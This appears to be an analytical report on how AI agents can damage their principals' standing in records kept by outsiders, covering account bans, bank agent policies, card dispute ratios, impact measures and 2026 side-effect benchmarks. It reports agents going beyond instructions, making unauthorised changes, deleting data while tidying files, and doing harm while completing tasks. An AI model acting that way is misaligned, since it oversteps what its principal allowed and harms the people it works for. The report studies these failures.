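On November 28, 2026, Noah Dunnagan, a support engineer at the software company Railway, posted a screenshot of a notice that Google had disabled a secondary account of his. Google disabled it while he was trying to prove his identity, which he had to do before he could use Antigravity's models. He lost Gmail and Google Photos along with Antigravity, according to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. The notice said that a bot might have created the account and that someone had probably used it with other accounts to break Google's rules.

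Millions of people saw the post, and many developers concluded that a mistake with Gemini could lock them out of their email. Google restored the account within a day. In a statement on November 30, it called the suspension "a mistake on our part" that had nothing to do with AI use. Its automated systems look for signs that someone has hijacked or abused an account, and in rare cases they flag one by mistake. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also attributed the lockout to security signals, as ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026) reports.

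Dunnagan came to agree. He had left the account idle for a long time and then used it to activate a gifted free trial, and he thought the combination had set off Google's fraud detection. Mohan gave much the same explanation.

This explanation is less reassuring about agents than about Gemini, because a cautious company might well give its agent an old, unused account to protect the main one, and then start a trial on it. Dunnagan's account apparently looked suspicious because it suddenly became active after a long period of disuse, and an agent logging in from a data centre would add another unusual sign.

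Google also said that when someone does break the rules for Gemini or Antigravity, its "standard approach" is to warn them first and then disable only that service, not their whole Google account. NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* reproduces the statement. Mohan had said something similar about Antigravity on November 16, before the controversy.

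This calls for some caution because a standard approach allows exceptions. NDTV Profit points out that Google's wider policy on generative AI lets it restrict a user's Google account after repeated violations in certain circumstances, and the subscribers suspended in February said they had received no warning. India TV's *Google admits mistake after users report sudden account bans* reports that another developer, Arlo Gilbert, said Google had suspended his whole account shortly after he tested a paid plan with an outside agent called Hermes. The timing doesn't prove that the test was the cause, and a security flag could explain his case as it did Dunnagan's. The effect on the person locked out is the same whether a policy rule or a fraud detector triggered the suspension.

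On December 1, Google wrote part of its assurance into new terms for Antigravity. Under these terms, a violation can lead only to the suspension of Antigravity itself, the user can appeal, and the rest of the Google account is unaffected, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Antigravity, i ban non colpiranno più l’account Google*. The terms also clarify much of what users had been asking about since February. Another program may now call the unmodified Antigravity as a tool, and users may add their own skills and plug-ins. Users still may not copy Antigravity's login tokens into other software, turn Antigravity into a proxy for another agent, or pool and resell access.

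The change covers only Antigravity. ASCII.jp's *Googleアカウント1回の違反で全停止の問題に進展？* (2026) explains that the terms for the ordinary Gemini app, Gmail, Photos and Drive still allow Google to suspend other products when a violation is serious enough. The new terms also don't prevent false positives in the security system. To address those, Google promised to improve the system and use text-message verification more widely, so that more people can unlock their accounts themselves. This should help an owner who has the right phone to hand, but an agent locked out overnight will usually have to wait until the owner is awake.

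### Losing one tool or losing the inbox

When a company loses a single AI tool, the damage is mostly confined to the work done in that tool, but it can still be considerable. Molina said that more than 60 people at Belo had lost their integrations, skills and conversation histories, at least temporarily. The company also had access to Gemini, but switching would have meant leaving the histories and connected processes behind. If the suspended subscription is the one the agent itself runs on, the agent stops mid-task and can't report why.

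But Belo could at least read its email. Molina could receive Anthropic's notice, look for the appeal form, complain in public and consider OpenAI's Codex as a replacement. TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* quotes a Reddit user who had lost ChatGPT and Claude accounts in the past and didn't much care, because it was easy to make new ones. The same user refused to take that chance with Gmail. (Making a new account after a ban isn't as safe as it sounds, since it may break the provider's terms and give it another account to link.)

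A business often needs its Google account to recover its other accounts. Suppose the furniture maker uses Google for its email, files and calendar, and the staff sign in to the accounting program with the same Google login. If Google locks the account by mistake, the staff can't open the accounting program, and they can't reset its password because the link goes to the locked inbox. They also can't read new orders or the email service's notice that too many of the company's messages have bounced.

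The company might be able to restore part of this without Google. If it owns its domain and can still log in to its registrar, it can direct new mail to another provider within a day or so, and then receive the reset links. The old messages and files remain locked. This won't work if the owner registered the domain through the same Google login. Under30CEO's *Google Account Disabled?* says most young companies rely on a single login provider for everything, and warns that one flag can freeze the whole business if a founder's personal Gmail account also controls the company's email system, domain and billing.

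Google says it doesn't delete emails, photos or files from a temporarily locked account, and that the user gets everything back after verification or a successful appeal. The screen Dunnagan saw reportedly showed a deletion date in October 2027 unless an appeal succeeded. That leaves plenty of time to save the data, but a small company that couldn't reach its invoices, orders or customer messages would be in trouble within days. Dunnagan got his account back in less than a day, with the help of a viral post and people at Google DeepMind. Sharma observes that most people in Dunnagan's position have only the appeal form.

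## Trust records kept by banks, card networks and marketplaces

A company that loses its Google account can set up email elsewhere, but a bad financial record is harder to leave behind because it names a person or business and competing firms can consult it. Changing banks doesn't clear a ChexSystems entry. Businesses that accept cards face a similar list called MATCH (Member Alert to Control High-Risk Merchants), which Mastercard's *Chargeback manual* includes among its compliance programmes. TheFinRate's *Chargeback Monitoring Programs* (2026), a blog guide for high-risk merchants, describes MATCH as an industry-wide database of terminated merchants and warns that a listed business will find it nearly impossible to get a new merchant account. That may be overstated, but an online shop that can't take cards can hardly trade, whereas a domain with a poor rating at Gmail can still reach customers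 who use Yahoo.

### Agents in customers' bank accounts

Axios published its report on agents in customers' bank accounts in October 2026, several weeks after Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can act on those accounts. The table combines National Law Review's summary of the banks' response with details from IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

| Firm | What it did in October 2026 | What it still allows or plans |
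|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Ruled out letting outside agents act inside customer accounts | Read-only data through providers such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | Said it was blocking agents that try to move clients' money | Controlled connections that can't move money, in development |
| Citigroup | Confirmed that agents may not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only access through approved providers |
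| Bank of America | Restricted agents' access to deposits | A system in which a person authorises money leaving the account |
| Wells Fargo | Announced terms that put the risk on the customer | Agents, unless the bank decides to block them |

There is little public evidence of harm so far. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Reuters confirmed that banks were blocking agents, but the claim that some agents had gone beyond their instructions came from Axios. Morgan Stanley began blocking agents although it said it had not seen any rogue ones on its platforms. Schwab stops only 10 to 20 attempts a week.

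Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could automatically move a household's savings from a checking account paying about 0.1% to an alternative paying 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. According to CBS News, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that most of the activity was customers using agents as they wished. He said this might break a bank's terms but was "in no way" a cyberattack. He thought banks should support such agents, perhaps with read-only access, but he too urged caution about letting them move money.

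A block stops one login and does not necessarily affect the customer's record. None of these reports describes a bank closing an account, or reporting a customer to ChexSystems, because of an agent. That risk is an inference from the banks' general rules.

A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' logins. An agent with the customer's password may still not behave like the customer. The version of Wells Fargo's agreement in force from May to November allowed the bank to collect keystroke and mouse-movement patterns to authenticate customers and prevent fraud. If a customer had typed slowly for years, an agent that filled in a payment form in half a second would stand out.

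### Why sharing a login can break the agreement

Under that same Wells Fargo agreement, customers promised to be the only users of their usernames and passwords and not to disclose them to anyone. A customer who typed the password into an agent's settings broke this promise before the agent did anything, and the bank could then cut off online access to all of the customer's accounts. The terms that replaced the agreement in November explicitly allow customers to use agents at their own risk, though Wells Fargo reserves the right to block particular tools.

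Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) takes a slightly different approach. Customers must keep their login credentials confidential, but the agreement also covers what happens if they let an agent use them:

- Chase treats the agent's instructions "as if they were taken by you personally", including mistakes and actions beyond the agent's authority.
- The customer has to monitor the agent, because Chase won't automatically screen what it does.
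- The customer must keep proof of having withdrawn consent and produce it if Chase asks.
- If an outsider makes a claim against Chase over something the agent did, the customer covers Chase's losses.
- Chase may suspend the customer's online access if it thinks the agent could compromise security.

These terms date from March 2026, seven months before JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, spoke publicly about rogue agents. In November, Citibank, Citizens and PNC also made customers responsible for what their agents do, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citibank holds customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent.

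Suppose the furniture maker banks with Chase and its agent pays a timber invoice twice. Under the agreement, the company authorised both payments, so it would have to ask the timber yard for a refund. If the owner instead reports the second payment as fraud, the bank will find that the correct password was used and see no sign of a break-in. It might then suspect the owner of making a false claim and report this to ChexSystems. No published case shows this happening to an agent's user, but the owner would be wise to mention the agent in the first phone call to the bank.

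Sources disagree on whether a customer could recover money that an agent lost. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* considers recovery highly unlikely, because laws such as the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act would treat handing over the login as voluntary. IBTimes UK calls the question unresolved and says the answer would depend on the circumstances, the law and the contract. The second view seems safer, since banks wrote these terms recently and, according to National Law Review, regulators have privately indicated that the law may need clarifying.

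### How card networks count disputes

A principal who sells things has a second record to protect. When a cardholder tells their bank that a purchase was fraudulent or never arrived, the bank can open a *dispute* and take the money back from the seller (a *chargeback*). Visa and Mastercard count these cases each month and deal with the seller through its *acquirer*, the bank or payment company that handles its card payments.

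Visa (2025) defines its ratio as follows:

$$\text{Visa ratio} = \frac{\text{fraud reports} + \text{disputes}}{\text{settled transactions}}$$

The ratio covers only purchases made without presenting a card, such as those on websites. It counts cases rather than dollars, so a dispute over a $10 candle counts as much as one over a $2,000 table. The formula adds fraud reports to disputes, so a sale that a bank reports as fraud and the cardholder also disputes can count twice. Visa leaves out disputes that the seller settles early enough through an approved process.

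Visa considers a seller "excessive" if it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and a ratio of at least 1.5%. The ratio limit was 2.2% in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region until April 2026. Mastercard's main threshold is also 1.5%, but its minimum is only 100 chargebacks. Redo's *The Mastercard excessive chargeback program flags you at 100 chargebacks* explains that a seller must exceed both numbers at once. A higher tier starts at 300 chargebacks and 3%.

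Card networks and mail providers both use percentages, but card networks also set minimum counts. These protect small sellers from a problem that small senders have at Gmail, where one complaint can put them over the daily limit. The minimums also mean that the same conduct can have different consequences on different cards.

### A shop that ships late

Suppose an online homeware shop takes 12,000 Visa orders and 7,000 Mastercard orders a month, and customers normally dispute 0.3% of them. The agent that manages the shop's stock and deliveries relies on a supplier's outdated figures, so a tenth of the month's orders leave the warehouse three weeks late. Of the customers affected, 12% ask their bank for the money back. For simplicity, all the disputes arrive in the same month and none involves fraud.

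| | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 12,000 | 7,000 |
| Usual disputes | 36 | 21 |
| Disputes over late orders | 144 | 84 |
| Total disputes | 180 | 105 |
| Ratio | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Minimum count | 1,500 | 100 |
| Seller over the threshold? | No | Yes |

The shop is now in Mastercard's programme but not in Visa's. If the agent had made the same mistake but 11% of the late customers had complained instead of 12%, Mastercard would have counted 98 chargebacks and the shop would have stayed out of its programme too.

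Mastercard automatically notifies the acquirer when a seller crosses the threshold, according to Chase's *Mastercard Excessive Chargeback Merchant (ECM) Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). It then bills the acquirer, so the seller hears about the problem from its payment provider. For sellers that exceed its limit more than once in 12 months, Visa's direct fee is $8 for each later dispute or fraud report, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page from the payment company Checkout.com. At the minimum of 1,500 cases a month, the fee comes to $12,000.

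Visa also monitors each acquirer's whole portfolio of sellers, with a much lower limit of 0.7%. If the shop's acquirer is over that limit, the $8 fee can apply to each dispute at any of its sellers with a ratio of 0.5% or more. For the homeware shop's 180 disputes, this would be $1,440. TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative* notes that Visa charges the acquirer, which may pass the fee on to the sellers responsible. An acquirer in this position has good reason to drop a seller long before the seller reaches Visa's own threshold, and if it closes the shop's account, the shop could be listed on MATCH.

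An agent can save money on refunds at the expense of its principal's standing. Late customers have little reason to call their banks when an agent refunds them promptly. But an agent instructed to keep refunds low will turn some of them away, and the month's accounts will look better only until those customers dispute the charges.

The shop and its agent are invented, and the card networks designed these programmes for shops run by people. But the formulas don't depend on who or what caused a dispute, so an agent's late deliveries should count the same as an employee's.

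### Lower limits from 2027

Small sellers will lose some of the protection of the minimum counts on April 1, 2027, when Mastercard replaces its current monitoring programme. *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program Explained*, by ChargebackHelp, a company that sells dispute management, says the existing categories will remain, but Mastercard will add new ones with a minimum dollar amount instead of a minimum of 100 chargebacks. A seller becomes a "High Dispute Merchant" if its fraud reports and other chargebacks total at least $5,000 in a month and their number equals at least 5% of the number of sales in the previous month. The seller must also have at least five cleared transactions, which almost any working shop will have.

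Suppose the furniture maker sells 60 tables a month to Mastercard customers at $1,250 each. Its agent answers delivery questions on the website and promises delivery in two weeks, but the workshop needs six. Four customers dispute the charge, so the chargebacks total $5,000 and the ratio is 6.7%. Four chargebacks are far too few to put the company in either network's programme in 2026, but they would be enough for Mastercard's new category from April 2027.

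There are no fees for the first six months in this category, so a company that corrects its delivery promises quickly should avoid them. After that, the fees start at $5,000 a month and eventually reach $25,000. To leave the category, a seller must stay below the limits for three consecutive months. Mastercard may also tell the banks that issue its cards about a seller that has been over the limit for two months or more, and those banks may then check the seller's transactions more closely.

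A harsher category applies to sellers whose fraud reports and chargebacks reach $10,000 and 50% of the previous month's sales. An ordinary shop should reach these levels only if its sales collapse. This could happen if the furniture maker stopped selling after a disastrous month, because disputes would keep arriving while the number of sales they are compared with fell.

Mastercard will also lower the 1.5% threshold in its existing programme to 1.3% in 2029, 1.1% in 2030 and 0.9% in 2031, while the minimum stays at 100 chargebacks. A shop whose agent keeps it just under today's limit would be well over the 2031 limit.

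### Seller metrics and contributor scores

Many small businesses sell through a marketplace, where the card network may record several sellers under one merchant identifier. One seller's disputes can then be hidden among the other sellers' sales. From April 2027, Mastercard will use each seller's own identifier in its existing categories wherever the transaction data includes one. A careless agent will then do less damage to the other sellers' shared record, but their good conduct will no longer hide the disputes it causes for the seller it works for.

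Marketplaces also keep their own records, usually with stricter limits. Amazon has for years told sellers who ship their own orders to keep late shipments below 4% and their *order defect rate* below 1%. This rate is the share of orders over 60 days that led to very poor feedback, a claim under Amazon's guarantee or a card chargeback. If the furniture maker sold 200 stools on Amazon in that period, two defective orders would bring its rate to 1%. Its agent could cause both by copying the wrong dimensions into a listing. Amazon can suspend a seller who misses these targets, and the seller cannot take its reviews and sales history to another marketplace.

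Some platforms score individual contributors in a similar way. HackerOne, where security researchers report software flaws to companies for rewards, has published a points system in which researchers gain 7 points for a report that leads to a fix and none for one that is only informative. They lose 5 points for a report that the company rejects as not applicable and 10 for spam. The platform also calculates each researcher's average points per report, called Signal, which companies can use to decide whose reports to accept.

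Suppose a researcher has earned 70 points from ten successful reports, which gives her a Signal of 7 points per report. She asks an agent to scan several companies' websites over a weekend and submit whatever it finds. It files 20 reports, of which two lead to fixes, eight are marked informative and ten are marked not applicable. She gains 14 points and loses 50, which leaves her with 34 points across 30 reports and a Signal of about 1.1. The two real flaws might have earned her money, but she could lose access to companies that accept reports only from researchers with a high Signal. She could have kept the two successes and avoided the penalties by checking each finding before submitting it.

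The harm to the seller's and the researcher's scores is inferred from the scoring rules, not from a documented case involving an agent. It is still easier to predict than harm to a mail reputation, because Amazon and HackerOne explain how they calculate their scores, while Google keeps its formula for domain reputation secret.

### Agents that identify themselves when they pay

Payment companies have been building ways for agents to pay without using a customer's password. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically so that a shop can recognise it. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reports that Visa and OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to let agents in OpenAI's products make *tokenised* payments. A token replaces the card number, so the agent never needs to see the number, and the issuer can cancel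 the token without replacing the card.

That same week, Mastercard and 30 other companies released Agent Pay for Machines, which lets software buy from other software. One intended use is for a small business owner to give an agent a budget to buy a domain and pay for hosting. Meta is developing Poppy, a protocol for telling companies that a personal agent is acting for a customer.

These schemes should make it easier to establish afterwards whether a person or an agent made a purchase. A bank could then cut off the agent without blocking the customer's own login. The schemes do much less to change whose record is affected, because the card behind the token still belongs to the customer and the agent has no credit history or bank account of its own. Robinhood, a brokerage app, goes further by giving agents separate accounts with isolated funds, spending limits and a kill switch. American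 Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Robinhood still leaves the risk with the customer.

An agent's mistake may also damage the record of a merchant that never used an agent. Suppose the furniture maker's agent orders 40 boxes of the wrong screws through one of these schemes, and the owner disputes the charge. The dispute counts toward the hardware shop's ratio, although the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered. Visa's published formula makes no exception for purchases by agents. If such mistakes become common, shops will have a good reason to refuse orders from agents, and the new signatures will help them do it. According to National Law Review, Amazon has already put technical blocks in place against Muse, and Delta and Yelp have also shut agents out.

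## Why the damage is hard to see from inside the task

In the example of the shop that shipped late, the agent had moved on to other orders long before the chargebacks arrived, and the shop heard about them from its payment provider. News of lost standing usually comes late and goes to the principal, if anyone, so the agent that caused the damage rarely learns of it.

### What the agent's tools return

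An agent knows its surroundings mainly through what its tools return. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a plausible set for an office assistant, with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. With tools like these, the furniture maker's agent could find an address, send an email, and read a reply or a bounce message, since both arrive in the mailbox. But it couldn't use them to see Gmail's rating of the company's domain.

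Even if the agent could log in to Google's dashboards, its run would end before the damage showed. It might finish the supplier search in ten minutes, while Google's complaint figures can take a day or longer to appear. Card disputes can take weeks, and a ChexSystems entry may go unnoticed for years.

Most of the feedback an agent gets during the run is positive. A mail server accepts a message within seconds, even if Gmail then puts it in the spam folder. If the agent judges its method by these acceptances, it has no reason to stop.

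A missing response can be worse than a misleading one, because the agent may repeat an action that doesn't need repeating. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li of what leading agents do when they don't know whether an action worked. When the first attempt was still in progress or the system had delivered the request twice, the agents repeated the action in 56% to 74% of episodes. In a mailing, that would send people a second copy, and those who didn't want the first would have another chance to complain.

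### Ten sessions on one domain

Suppose a company runs its agent in ten separate sessions on the same day, one for each salesperson. Each session sends 100 messages to Gmail users from the company's domain, and all of them reach the inbox. Four sessions draw one complaint each, and the other six draw none. Google counts four complaints in 1,000 messages, a rate of 0.4%, above its 0.3% limit.

No session would see that figure. Even if Google immediately reported each complaint to the session that caused it, six sessions would see a complaint rate of 0% and four would see 1%. The six would have no reason to slow down, and the other four could attribute a single complaint to bad luck.

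A session without complaints is also weak evidence that the complaint rate is healthy. If each message independently has a 0.4% chance of drawing a complaint, a session of 100 messages has about a 67% chance of drawing none. At a healthy rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 90%. The pooled figures are much more informative, because at the healthy rate, a day with 1,000 messages would bring four or more complaints only about 2% of the time.

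No single session could have kept the company out of trouble either. If one of the four sessions had avoided its complaint, the rate would have been 0.3%, which is still too high. If that session had sent nothing, the rate would have been three complaints in 900, or 0.33%.

Memory could help an agent see the combined effect of its sessions, but many agents start each session without any record of earlier ones. Agents that do keep notes may leave out the damage. After the supplier search, the furniture maker's agent would probably write that it had emailed 400 addresses and obtained 11 quotes. It wouldn't mention the complaints, because those went to Google, so next month it would read the note and use the same method again.

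### A model with a hidden part

Even if all this information reached the agent, the task's measure of success would still be a problem, because the furniture maker asked only for suppliers and prices.

A small model makes this precise. Let $s$ be the part of the world that the task is about and the agent can see, such as the list of quotes. Let $r$ be the company's standing, a number between 0 and 1 that the agent can't see. The reward for an action $a$ depends on $s$ alone:

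$$R(s, r, a) = R(s, a)$$

Suppose the quotes are worth 10 points and each hour of work subtracts 1 point. The agent can email all 400 addresses, which takes one hour and lowers $r$ by 0.2. Or it can look for suppliers that invite enquiries and write only to those, which takes four hours and leaves $r$ unchanged. The last column of the table adds $20r$ points at the end of the task, for a company that starts with $r = 0.9$.

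| Action | Task reward | Final $r$ | Reward plus $20r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email everyone | 9 | 0.7 | 23 |
| Write only where invited | 6 | 0.9 | 24 |

If only the task reward counts, emailing everyone scores 9 against 6, no matter how low the company's standing is or how far it falls. A more capable agent would reach the same answer more reliably.

Adding $20r$ reverses the choice, but only if the agent can estimate what its emails do to $r$. Write $w$ for the weight on standing (20 here) and $\hat{\delta}$ for the drop that the agent expects from emailing everyone. Because the careful route costs 3 points of task reward, the agent will choose it only if

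$$w\,\hat{\delta} > 3$$

An agent that gives standing, $r$, a weight of 20 will email everyone unless it expects that to lower $r$ by more than 0.15. If it assumes its emails have no effect on standing, it adds the same $20r$ to the totals for both options and still emails everyone.

In this version the agent needs to estimate only the change in $r$, not its level. When there is a threshold, as is common in practice, it needs to estimate both. Suppose the company instead loses 5 points if $r$ ends below 0.65. If $r$ starts at 0.9, emailing everyone lowers it to 0.7 and is still the better choice. If $r$ starts at 0.8, emailing everyone lowers it to 0.6, so the total is 4 and the careful route is better. Even an agent that knew exactly how much its emails would lower $r$ would have to guess where $r$ started.

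A developer could instead train an agent by trial and error on a reward that includes $r$, so that the agent learns which actions score badly without explicitly estimating $r$. But calculating that reward requires measuring $r$, and mailbox providers do not share their measurements.

Standing also affects later tasks. When $r$ is low, customers don't see the company's invoices. If the agent's reward covered the invoices as well as the supplier search, the agent would have some reason to protect $r$ even without a separate reward term for it. But the search ends before the next invoice goes out.

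### Impact measures

An *impact measure* is a formula that penalises an agent for side effects, such as reducing what can be done later. It needs no list of possible damage, so two well-known measures might seem able to protect a person's standing even if nobody thought to include it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state of the world to another. In the notation used here, a full state $x$ combines the visible part $s$ and the hidden part $r$. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

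$$\text{Reach}(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_{\pi}(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_{\pi}(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs if it follows plan $\pi$, and $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts states that take longer to reach. *Relative reachability* compares the actual state $x_t$ with a baseline state $x'_t$, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

$$d(x_t; x'_t) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{y \in X} \max\big(\text{Reach}(x'_t; y) - \text{Reach}(x_t; y),\, 0\big)$$

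The sum runs over the set $X$ of all states, so $d$ is the average loss of reachability. The agent's reward falls by $\beta d$, where the designer chooses $\beta$.

In a small example with four states, the company either has quotes or doesn't, and its standing is either good or bad. Lost standing never recovers, quotes can't be returned, and $\gamma = 1$. At the start, the agent can reach all four states. After emailing everyone, it has quotes and bad standing and can reach only that state, so it has lost three of the four and $d = 3/4$. After the careful route, it has quotes and good standing. It can stay in that state or still ruin the standing later, so it has lost two of the four and $d = 2/4$. The extra $1/4$ from emailing everyone comes from the damaged standing. With the rewards of 9 and 6, the careful route is better for any $\beta$ above 12.

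If the agent's model leaves out standing, only two states remain, with quotes and without. Both routes lose one of them, so the penalty is 1/2 either way and doesn't affect which route the agent chooses.

Real sender reputation does recover, but with $\gamma = 1$ the measure penalises only what the agent can never undo. It therefore adds no penalty for harming a domain's reputation if that reputation will eventually recover. A lower $\gamma$ also penalises slow recovery. If each step is a day and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a state that is 25 days away counts for 0.78 instead of 1.

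Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which protects the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and $Q_i(x,a)$ is the reward the agent could expect on the $i$th of them if it took action $a$ now and then did its best on that goal alone. The symbol $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

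$$R_{\text{AUP}}(x,a) = R(x,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(x,a) - Q_i(x,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(x,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, getting an invoice read and booking a delivery van. If the agent does nothing, their values are 0.95 and 0.80. Emailing everyone cuts the first to 0.60 and doesn't change the second. The penalty is 0.35/1.75, or 0.2, and with the paper's default $\lambda$ of 0.67 it lowers the agent's score by 0.134. If the task reward is 1 for emailing everyone and 0.9 for the careful route, which affects neither auxiliary goal, the scores become 0.866 and 0.9, and the agent takes the careful route. If the agent's model doesn't include Gmail's response, the invoice value stays at 0.95, the penalty is zero, and the agent emails everyone.

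Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without side effects such as getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. They generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. This is encouraging because nobody would have to think of domain reputation in advance. But even a random goal can only protect something that makes a difference in the agent's model. They also suggest that a few task-related goals would work when the agent can't see the whole world, but they explicitly call this speculation.

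### What impact measures need to know

Either measure can penalise lost standing only with a model of how the outside party will respond. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and the agent used the states it had visited to learn reachability. An email agent has no perfect model of Gmail, and if it has never seen a domain lose its reputation, it has no data from which to learn about that loss.

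The damage is also harder to see because it often comes after the action that caused it. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still whole when the agent's action is scored, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. An unwanted email is similar because nobody has complained yet when the agent sends it. Their paper and *Conservative Agency* both address this by comparing two projected futures, one with the action and one without, but the projection has to reach far enough ahead to include the damage. The planning agents in *Conservative Agency* looked nine steps ahead, which was plenty in a grid world. If each step is a tool call, nine steps after sending an email may be less than a minute.

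The agent must also give weight to later use of the account. In Turner and colleagues' set-up, no auxiliary goal can be pursued once the episode ends, so every $Q_i$ falls to zero when the agent finishes. Finishing therefore incurs the full penalty of $\lambda$, whether the agent behaved well or badly beforehand. The penalty on earlier actions covers only what they take away from the rest of the episode, so it leaves out any effect on next week's invoices.

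A later approach, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), comes closer by rewarding the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. It gives every possible goal state the same weight, so a state in which an invoice gets read counts no more than any other. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested learning the weights from human feedback, which would let a company indicate that its invoices matter.

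The baseline can also create perverse incentives. An agent that compares the present with the starting state has a reason to stop the company's own newsletter if it lowers the domain's reputation. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent with this baseline took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for getting a domain off a blocklist might then have a reason to get it listed again. In their experiments, an agent with that baseline rescued a vase and then put it back to break. Both papers avoid these incentives by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. But Turner and colleagues' formula still penalises changes in either direction, so an agent could lose points for repairing the company's email authentication.

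Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that exact relative reachability is impractical outside grid worlds because it compares every pair of states. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, researchers have mostly studied side effects in agents built on language models by testing for them.

### What the 2026 benchmarks score

SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, has 201 office tasks involving email, a calendar and support tickets, built from 47 templates. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's changes and flags any that aren't on the list, apart from minor bookkeeping. The researchers ran 11 models once on every task, for 2,211 runs in all. The agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the organisation, for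 instance through an email to a customer.

SABench comes closest to measuring account standing when it checks whether the agent had permission to send an email and whether the email left the organisation. It doesn't check what the recipient or the recipient's mailbox provider did next. The paper states that it measures unauthorised action rather than actual harm, and that it doesn't cover effects of memory between sessions.

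*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents, using six models in total, on 500 scenarios in about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks for a messy folder to be tidied, and a careless agent deletes the only copy of the company's production passwords along with the junk files. The researchers logged the agents' commands and tool calls, compared the files before and after, and applied fixed rules to decide whether the agent had gone too far. The rate at which agents went too far ranged from 0.2% to 27.7% across combinations of agent and model.

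The paper acknowledges that its rules miss changes in places the researchers don't observe, such as a remote service, and proposes listing, before the test begins, every place an agent might write to. That list would still miss damage to a sender's standing, because the agent writes only to a mail server, and the mailbox provider later updates its own record of the sender.

The most striking figures come from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*. Their benchmark has 150 coding tasks, each with one test for success and another for a particular kind of harm. One task asks for a script that merges two files and can safely run more than once. An agent meets this requirement by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to change. Four leading agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but completed only 37.0% without the harm. In the other 58.2% they succeeded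 and did the harm as well. (The figures don't quite add up because of rounding.)

These rates don't estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary work, because the researchers had other models reword each harmless task, up to five times, until an agent completed it and did the harm. They then kept the 150 highest-rated of the 1,046 tasks this produced. Three human reviewers judged a sample of 25 and found 84% valid by majority vote. The benchmark still shows that completing a task is poor evidence that the agent did no harm.

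It also excludes damage to standing by design. The harm tests inspect the final state of a sealed container and make no network calls. The models that rated the tasks gave higher scores to harms that a program could check offline, and a program could not check a complaint rate stored at Google that way.

Two other projects come close to addressing the problem. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) extends the earlier taxonomy to agents that keep running across sessions, with labels for contaminated memory, messages sent through the wrong channel and unsafe unattended automation, but it still classifies a recorded run. Kovalenko and Redchych's test environment, EffectWorld, labels each tool by its effect on the world. It treats sending an email as irreversible because people have read it, even though the only change in the sender's mailbox is a new message. But the label applies to the tool, so a reply to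 a customer and the 400th cold email get the same label, and both are acceptable once the user has confirmed them.

None of these five projects measures an agent's effect on a record that an outside party keeps and the agent can't see. Such a test would need a simulated mailbox provider that updates a sender score after every message, using a rule hidden from the agent. It would also need simulated recipients who sometimes complain hours later, and several sessions that send from the same domain. The company would then send its ordinary invoices, and the test would compare how many reached the inbox with the number in a copy of the simulation where the agent had done nothing. Some of the harmful campaigns would have to be ones the user had approved, because the user's permission doesn't protect the company's reputation.

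The provider's rule would be the weak point of such a test. Google's formula is secret, so the researchers would have to invent a rule or borrow something like RepuScore's. Using several rules would be wise, since an agent that did well under only one might have learned the quirks of the simulation.

### Blindness or weak motivation

One good objection to blaming hidden records is that the rules on spam complaints and rate limits are public, and a capable model was very likely trained on them. It can predict that 400 strangers will dislike an unsolicited email without seeing Gmail's rating of the sender. On this view, the agent could foresee the damage well enough, but either disregarded it or had instructions that gave it no reason to avoid it.

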